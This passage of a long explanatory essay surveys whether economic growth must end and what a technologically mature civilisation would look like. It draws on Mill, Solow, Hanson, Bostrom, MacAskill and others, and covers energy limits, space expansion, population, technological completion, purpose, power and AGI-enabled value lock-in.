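| 10 times | 7.9 times | 10% | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times | 63 times | 10% | 9.2 times | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 501 times | 10% | 9.9 times | 99% |

With poor substitutes, welfare can never rise more than tenfold. Murphy could therefore be right that fixed energy stops growth, but energy would then take an ever larger share of income. If its share stayed small and stable, growth could continue. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a paper on automation, defines a bottleneck as an input whose quantity or marginal value must grow without limit for output to do so. Energy meets that definition under both formulas, so calling it a bottleneck doesn't show whether growth will stop.

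Nobody knows how well other goods would replace energy in an economy a thousand times richer. It's also unclear what people would spend 99 per cent of their income on. Software, films and virtual holidays need few resources once they exist, but competition tends to push their price down to the cost of making a copy. A human therapist's attention could stay expensive, but only because its supply can't grow much. High spending on such things would reflect their scarcity and wouldn't by itself make anyone better off.

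Lasting growth on fixed energy therefore needs a steady supply of better techniques or designs, so the economists' account of how growth might survive a limit on energy is of little help once technology has stopped improving. Designs for art and entertainment might still get better, though Hanson expects strongly diminishing returns there too. If virtual worlds improved by 4 per cent a year, they would be a billion times better after 529 years. Someone should then be willing to trade their present world for a one-in-two-billion chance of the future one, even if losing left them with a world half as good. Hanson doubts that people care so much about differences in design.

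Smith also expects growth to stop eventually, because people will have what they want or will change their desires to match what they have. He adds that economists' "long-term" growth trends cover a few decades and were never meant to be extended over centuries. Murphy conceded after the dinner that quality of life might keep improving for thousands of years, but he doubted it could do so at 2 per cent a year. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when growth will slow and whether energy or a lack of better ideas will cause it to.

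### Growth from expansion alone

A civilisation with finished technology could still grow by collecting more matter and energy. Suppose its output is proportional to its resources *R*, which increase at best with the cube of time, so that *R* = *kt*³ for some constant *k*. Resources then increase by 3*kt*² a year, and dividing this by *R* gives the growth rate:

*R*′/*R* = 3/*t*

The annual growth rate would be 2 per cent after 150 years of expansion, 0.3 per cent after 1,000 and 0.0003 per cent after a million. Between the thousandth year and the millionth, the economy would become a billion times larger. At a steady 2 per cent a year, the same growth would take about 1,050 years.

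Even a growth rate of 3/*t* is optimistic, because it assumes expansion at close to the speed of light through evenly spread stars. Our galaxy is a disc whose main layer of stars is about a thousand light-years thick. Once expansion has reached well beyond that distance, the number of stars within reach grows roughly as the square of time, and the growth rate falls to about 2/*t*.

Nearly all of this growth would happen at the frontier. A star system that people had fully developed thousands of years earlier would have no new resources of its own, and its inhabitants would see almost no growth.

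### Interest and investment

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill argued that every country has a minimum rate of profit, below which people won't save merely to get richer. This minimum depends on how patient people are and how safe their investments are. Without new inventions or new places to invest, each addition to capital (such as machines and buildings) lowers the rate of profit until it reaches the minimum. Capital then stops growing, and so does the economy. Economists called this the *stationary state*.

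Mill thought that rich countries were always close to the stationary state, in which capital stops growing. English government bonds paid a little over 3 per cent. If people were willing to save for 1 per cent, he wrote, a few years without improvements or foreign investment would bring returns down to that level. Inventions kept postponing this, as did investment in lands not yet farmed intensively. Settling other star systems could have the same effect, but it would absorb less and less capital relative to the size of the economy as expansion slowed.

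The growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956 gives a similar result. Let *K* be the stock of capital and *Y* yearly output. People save a fraction *s* of output, and a fraction *δ* of the capital wears out each year. With fixed technology and a fixed workforce, each extra machine adds less than the one before, so capital grows only until saving just covers replacements:

*sY* = *δK*

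If people save 24 per cent of output and 6 per cent of capital wears out each year, growth stops when capital equals four years' output. Investment then only replaces what wears out. If capital earns a third of all income, its annual return after subtracting wear is 2.3 per cent. If people saved a third of output instead, output would eventually rise by 18 per cent and then stop growing again, and the return on capital would fall to zero.

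People may not save a fixed fraction, of course. A rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey relates the interest rate *r* to their reasons for saving:

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People who expect to be richer later need a higher return to save now. With *ρ* at 1 per cent, *θ* at 1.5 and growth of 2 per cent, the interest rate is 4 per cent. If growth ends, the rate falls to 1 per cent, which corresponds to Mill's minimum.

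Even at 1 per cent a year, a fortune would grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 years if its owners spent none of it. In an economy of fixed size, that could happen only if they bought up what everyone else had. Mill suggested limiting how much any one person could inherit, and such a limit would matter more if nobody could get rich by inventing something.

### Rents on what stays scarce

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* models an economy in which automation makes some goods very cheap while land, energy connections and human attention remain scarce. Rents on the scarce things rise exactly when people spend less in total on the automated goods. If the price of those goods halves and people buy 50 per cent more, they have money left over and bid up land rents. If they buy three times as much, they have less to spend on land, and rents fall.

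This effect ends when automated goods stop getting cheaper. Rents would then be stable unless the population grew and more people competed for the same land and energy. Land could still become more expensive relative to its rent, because its price is roughly the yearly rent divided by the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate of rents. In the example above, if rents had been growing at 2 per cent, that difference would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1 when growth stopped. A plot would then sell for 100 years' rent instead of 50, and people without land would find it harder to buy any from their wages.

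### Would incomes fall to subsistence?

Average incomes have risen because output has grown faster than population. Hanson argued in *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that this can't last. Even if incomes doubled only once a century, they would rise by a factor of 10<sup>3000</sup> in a million years. Population could easily keep growing after incomes stopped rising, so most of our distant descendants would have barely enough to survive and reproduce. Hanson thinks they would be basically happy anyway.

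Birth rates fall as countries get richer, which seems to contradict this. Hanson answers that some groups, such as the Hutterites, a Christian community that lives on communal farms, have grown much faster than the people around them. If such a group begins as one person in 10,000 and grows by 2 per cent a year while the rest of the population stays the same size, it will outnumber the rest after about 465 years.

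Expansion into space couldn't keep up with steady population growth. Hanson puts today's average income at about twenty times subsistence. If people still had that much after 1,000 years of expansion, and population then grew by 1 per cent a year while resources followed the cube law, average income would fall to subsistence in about 400 years. Slower population growth would only delay this, because the growth rate of resources, 3/*t*, falls below even 0.01 per cent a year after 30,000 years. A population of software minds could grow much faster.

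Hanson allows one exception, "strong central controls" on reproduction. A reader replied that such controls are likely, because whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it causes problems. Poor regions with high fertility might then exist alongside richer ones.

Mill hoped that people would choose to have smaller families without being forced to by government. He argued that prudence and public opinion would encourage this once workers saw that a newcomer could get a job only by displacing someone. He expected the stationary state, in which wealth stops growing, to be a considerable improvement on the England of his day, provided that population stayed in check and wealth was more evenly spread. Adam Smith, by contrast, had thought that ordinary people must be "pinched and stinted" in such a state.

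Hanson's argument is a serious problem for voluntary restraint, because families that don't limit their size will have more descendants. But the argument only works if each generation inherits the habit of having large families. People leave strict communities, and those communities change. A few centuries of high fertility in some groups wouldn't show that it can last for thousands of years.

Secure property could also protect some people. If each community owned a fixed share of the available energy and could defend it, a fast-growing community would impoverish only itself. Communities with stable populations would stay rich, but most people might eventually live in poor ones. To prevent that, every community would have to limit its population or give each new person enough resources to live well. Enforcing such a rule would be very hard across settlements many light-years apart.

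Hanson returned to the essay about 15 years later, in a post on cultural drift. He still thought that modern behaviour was poorly adapted to survival and reproduction, but admitted that he had given little thought to how hard and painful the return to well-adapted behaviour might be.

Mill's stationary state differs from technological saturation. In his version, capital and population stop growing, but inventions can continue, and people use them to shorten the working day. Once technology stopped improving, capital and population might still grow as people settled new star systems, but there would be no new inventions to reduce anyone's work.

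### Is near-zero growth the normal condition?

If growth has to end, a civilisation that lasts long enough will spend nearly all its history with almost no growth. Vinding therefore regards the present as "an extremely special time". Karnofsky calculates that there can be at most about 82 centuries of growth at 2 per cent or more a year, so this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries ever. Those centuries would be less than 1 per cent of the history of a civilisation that lasted a million years. Repeated collapses could allow more centuries of fast growth, because a ruined economy has room to grow again.

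Growth of 2 per cent a year can't be normal in any very long history, so the present would be typical only if civilisation were to end fairly soon. We usually shouldn't assume that we live at an exceptional time, but that principle doesn't make such growth normal. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky suggests looking at history as an observer billions of years old would. To such an observer, growth at the current rate has only just begun.

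Vinding also suggests that the fastest growth may already be over. The world economy grew by about 6 per cent a year around 1965 but by about 3 per cent half a century later, even though it had doubled three times in between and earlier doublings had generally come with faster growth. Vinding last updated the essay in November 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI, and left open the possibility of a new acceleration. Hanson estimated that a new era of growth might bring a doubling time of one to two weeks. If the economy doubled every 15 days, it would grow as much in about eight years as it would in 3,000 years of doubling every 15 years.

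Today's fast growth doesn't necessarily make this the most influential period. Vinding compares civilisation to a patterned balloon, on which small marks made during inflation become large ones. Changes made during fast growth might spread in the same way, and a civilisation spanning countless stars would be harder to influence. But Vinding acknowledges that influence might depend on something else, such as the absolute amount of growth or the number of people alive. If it depends on the number of people alive, a person in a small prehistoric population may have had more influence than anyone today.

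## What would remain to discover, choose and contest once technology was finished?

Bostrom calls the state of having finished technology *technological maturity*. In 2013 he defined it as having capabilities that give close to the maximum feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation's electric motors could still be imperfect, as long as further improvements would hardly change what people can do.

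### Would people eventually develop everything possible?

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a *technological completion conjecture*, which is that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The order of research wouldn't matter in the long run, because if nobody funds one route to a capability, people may find another, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

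The conjecture could be false, because some technology might obey the laws of physics but be too hard to develop, however long people tried. People might also never develop a technology they could have developed, even though other research continued. And if they obtain a capability, they may choose not to use it, so we can infer little from the conjecture about how a mature civilisation would live.

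The condition that development continues is important because technology could stagnate before it reaches maturity. Bostrom sorted humanity's possible futures into extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau and "posthumanity". On a plateau, technology levels off before it fundamentally changes the human condition. A civilisation counts as posthuman if, for example, it has more than a trillion people or a life expectancy above 500 years. Neither would require anything close to the best possible technology, so even a posthuman civilisation could stagnate far below maturity.

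A plateau also differs from maturity because a new discovery could end it. If the chance of such a discovery were 1 per cent each century, the plateau would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000. Bostrom therefore thinks a permanent plateau is unlikely, unless the chance of ending it keeps shrinking fast enough. If that chance started at 1 per cent and halved every century, the plateau would have a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever. He suggests that a very stable government with strong surveillance powers could keep reducing the chance in this way if it preferred to keep things as they were.

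### How would anyone know that technology was finished?

Engineers can sometimes show that a technology is possible long before they can build it, by simulating it or deriving its behaviour from known physics. Such a result can prove that technology is unfinished. Proving that technology is finished is usually much harder, because engineers would have to show that no better design exists.

We can sometimes prove that a method can't be improved by a particular measure. Suppose a program has to put five numbers in order by comparing two at a time. The numbers could start in any of 120 orders, and each comparison has two outcomes, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 orders. Every method therefore sometimes needs at least seven comparisons. A known method never needs more than seven, so no other method can have a lower maximum.

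But no general procedure can certify that a design is the best possible. Suppose, for example, that someone had a checker that could always calculate the length of the shortest program that prints a given file. They could then write a second program that goes through all possible files in order and prints the first one that no program shorter than a billion bits can print. This second program would need only the checker and a few extra lines, perhaps a million bits in total, yet it would print a file that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. Making the checker longer doesn't help, because one can always replace the billion with a larger number. So the checker can't exist. People can still search for shorter programs, and a long enough search will find the shortest, but in general they won't know that they have found it.

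Some problems have no fastest program. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, for certain problems, any program can be replaced by another that is exponentially faster on all but a finite number of inputs. The replacement can be improved in the same way, and so on without end. Blum constructed these problems for the proof, and the faster programs might be faster only on inputs too large for any real computer.

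Programs and inputs are finite in practice, so someone could in principle test every program up to a certain length, with a time limit on each run. But there are about 10<sup>301</sup> programs of 1,000 bits, and Krauss and Starkman estimated that a civilisation could never erase more than about 10<sup>120</sup> bits.

A long period without improvement would be only weak evidence that technology was finished. Mathematicians had multiplied tables of numbers, called matrices, in the same way for over a century when Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969. By a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if researchers have found no improvement in 1,000 years, they still have about an even chance of finding one in the next 1,000. The rule applies when they initially know nothing about how likely improvements are, so a known physical limit would justify more confidence that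 no improvement remained.

A civilisation could therefore be almost sure that its motors and heat pumps were finished but uncertain whether its software was. If it wrongly concluded that its software was finished too and stopped looking for improvements, it would stagnate without knowing it.

### What would be left to find out?

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress was nearing its end because of its own success. A science with a bounded subject, such as geography, eventually runs out of major discoveries, and Stent thought prosperity would weaken the ambition that drives people to make them. The journalist John Horgan took up the idea in *The End of Science* (1996), arguing that scientists would never again match discoveries such as evolution, relativity and the structure of DNA, and would be left with details and untestable speculation.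 Horgan expected applied science to continue, so on his account the great discoveries could end long before technology was finished.

Even if Stent and Horgan are right about the basic laws of nature, a great deal would remain to discover about the consequences of those laws, just as someone who knows all the rules of chess still has a great deal to learn about the game.

Mathematics can never be complete. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent list of axioms covers ordinary arithmetic and a program could write the list out, some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from it. Mathematicians could add one of these statements as a new axiom, but the longer list would leave other truths unprovable. A civilisation with finite memory and energy would eventually have to stop doing mathematics, but there would still be more to discover. Most of what remained might be dull,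 though, such as the products of ever larger numbers.

Sandberg suggested that culture and other forms of value might keep growing after knowledge levels off, but they couldn't grow forever by producing new works in a fixed amount of memory. Bostrom points out that a closed system with a finite number of states must eventually either stop changing or repeat itself. Even if it had infinitely many states, people might be able to tell only a finite number of them apart.

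But that limit is very far away. Writers would never run out of new combinations of words, but they might run out of novels that seemed new in any way readers cared about.

### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well. They would no longer need to do anything for practical reasons, a condition he calls "post-instrumental", and could change human nature as they like. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander contrasts this with the "shallow" utopias of most earlier writers, where people still face scarcity and illness but handle them better.

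The end of paid work is the easier part of the problem, and Bostrom's answer to it is a culture of leisure. But many leisure activities are also means to something else. People exercise to stay healthy and read to learn, and sufficiently advanced technology might give them the health and the knowledge directly. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) calls this an "existentialist threat", in contrast to the existential threat from AI that Bostrom had earlier written about. Agatonović (2025) has a related worry about autonomous machines, because work has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves.

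Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists some of the answers Bostrom considers. People could try to make the universe more interesting, honour the traditions of their elders, orient themselves towards the good, or seek enchantment. They could also give each other purposes. If a friend wants you to do something yourself, having a machine do it wouldn't fulfil the wish. Sport already works like this, since taking a taxi around a marathon course is faster than running it but doesn't count as running a marathon.

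The reviewer at Arena Magazine objects that Bostrom considers only how humans would fare, and calls it a fantasy that people with our present biology and desires would rule a solved universe. This is a fair complaint about the book's scope. But people who could redesign themselves would still have to decide what to want, and being able to choose any desire would make that decision harder.

Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is more sympathetic to Bostrom, and suspects that many critics can't imagine living well in a very different culture. But the reviewer found Bostrom's long discussion of whether huge populations and long lives would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting confusing. Part of the difficulty is that being interested and being interesting are different. A civilisation that could edit minds could abolish boredom, but that wouldn't create anything new to discover.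 If a trillion people competed to make the last 10,000 important discoveries, at most one person in 100 million could be the first to make one.

People could also lose practical purpose long before novelty runs out. Human effort becomes unnecessary once machines do everything better than people, which could happen while technology is still improving quickly. The machines would run out of important inventions only once technology was mature.

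### Who would hold power?

A weak country can sometimes defeat a stronger one by inventing a better weapon. Once technology was finished, if knowledge had spread, every group would have access to equally good technology. The outcome of a conflict would then depend more on how much matter and energy each side controlled, where it was, and how well it was organised.

Early decisions could have lasting effects. If two groups can both send probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the group that launches first will reach every star along its route first, and its rival cannot overtake it by inventing a faster engine.

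In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers what would happen if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever received them first could then keep them indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. People could agree on a fairer method, but any mistake in it might last just as long. Later trade could change who owned what, but the first owners would still strongly influence the result.

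The effect depends on how strong the defender's advantage is. If an attacker needed ten times the defender's resources, any group with more than one-eleventh of the total could hold out against everyone else combined. If both sides needed equal resources, a group would need more than half of the total. In the past, defensive advantages such as castles and trenches lasted only until someone developed a better way to attack. At technological maturity, nobody could invent a better attack or a better defence, so whichever side had the advantage then would keep it.

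### Institutions that last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that artificial general intelligence could make institutions far more durable than any in history. They call a feature of the future "locked in" when something greatly reduces the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. A locked-in society could still keep changing within narrow limits.

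Governments have fallen or changed for several reasons. Foreign armies conquered many of them, including Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich, which lasted 12 years. Some changed when their rulers died, although Sandberg's analysis indicates that the average dictator would have held power only about four years longer without ageing. New technology spread new values, as when printing helped spread Protestantism. Governments also fell to rebellions, often because soldiers or officials they relied on turned against them.

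A world government would have no foreign enemies, at least on Earth. It could staff its army and police with loyal AI systems that don't age, and once technology was finished, no new invention would upset its plans. It would still need to keep its values intact, and copying them accurately would be the easy part of that. If each copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With eleven copies, the chance is less than one in a billion.

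Applying old values to new situations is harder. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could restart unaltered copies of its original AI system whenever a difficult case arose. It could explain the case differently to each copy and have the copies discuss it. If they still disagreed, the institution could pick a safe option and keep its AI systems away from the subject in future. A very cautious institution might ban any philosophy that could change its values, or even halt technological progress.

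That last possibility is a problem for the completion conjecture. An institution powerful enough to last for millions of years might stop research long before technology was finished, because new technology could threaten it. Whether civilisation reaches maturity could therefore depend on who first gains lasting power and what they want.

Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfered. These claims are mainly about what is feasible, rather than whether anyone would do it. They depend on people learning how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge is an unsolved problem.

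MacAskill thinks people could start the process before they had all the technology it needs. A government might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Twenty such periods would last about ten million years. But if the government had a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each period, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting through all 20, so it would also have to make each period safer than the last.

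Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, responds to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument. Hanson points out that cities, clubs and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing it, and it "consistently rots". He doubts that one power will take over the world, and expects that even if one did, it would face competition from aliens in about a billion years. He adds that a central authority strong enough to keep values open to debate might lock them in itself.

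The comparison with software is less convincing for a mature civilisation. Old programs often stop working because the machines and programs around them have changed, and this would happen less often once technology stopped improving. But people could still form new alliances, religions and tastes, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that they can't identify and exclude every source of change in an institution's values.

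Expansion into space would also threaten a stable institution. The institution would have to stop dissenters from leaving, because it could never catch any who escaped at the highest possible speed. If it aimed only to survive, it could limit itself to a few neighbouring star systems, where messages would take a few years to arrive, but it would have to watch everyone within them.

### Can we predict anything about such a world?

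Vinge described the singularity as an opaque wall across the future. In Hanson's 1998 symposium, Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that we can foresee something of what comes after it.

Nielsen began by pointing out that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would win the 1996 US presidential election, but there were good reasons to think it very likely. The laws of physics also rule some things out. If relativity is correct, even a superintelligence can't send a message faster than light. Physicists can discover further limits without discovering new physics. In 1982 they noticed that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, although this follows from rules they had known since the 1920s.

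Nielsen also gave an example from computing, in which a computer must work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. He wrote that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve this problem efficiently. The claim about ordinary computers is a theorem, but in 1998 the claim about quantum computers was only a widely held expectation.

Bostrom went further and predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that would spread in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several agents competed, he thought economics could predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested that the future might have a small number of "tracks", each leading to the arrangement of matter that best satisfied some set of values. To predict the outcome, we would need to work out what values the creators of the first superintelligence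 would have.

Nielsen's exclusions have held up well where they follow directly from well-tested physics. Lloyd's limit on computing speed was less secure, because it depended on an assumption that Jordan later showed to be false. Even a secure limit gives only a maximum. The speed of light prevents a civilisation from spreading more than 1,000 light-years in 1,000 years, but it does not determine whether the civilisation will spread at all.

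If technology ends close to its physical limits, we can predict some of it more accurately for the distant future than for the next few decades. Bostrom compares this to a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to guess but whose destination is known. We can't say how efficient heat pumps will be in 2050. But if people still use them in a million years, the second law of thermodynamics will limit their efficiency, and a mature civilisation could probably get close to that limit.

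Bostrom's prediction of a colonisation wave depends on an assumption about motives as well as physics. It is plausible because a single group that wanted more resources and was free to leave could start the wave, but a stable institution might prevent anyone from leaving. His tracks are even harder to predict because they depend on whose values prevail, which Finnveden and colleagues think is still undecided. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future social and political institutions.

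Even if we knew which values had won, Bostrom admitted that it could be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would satisfy them best. This is another search for a best possible design, and even the civilisation carrying it out might never know whether it had succeeded.
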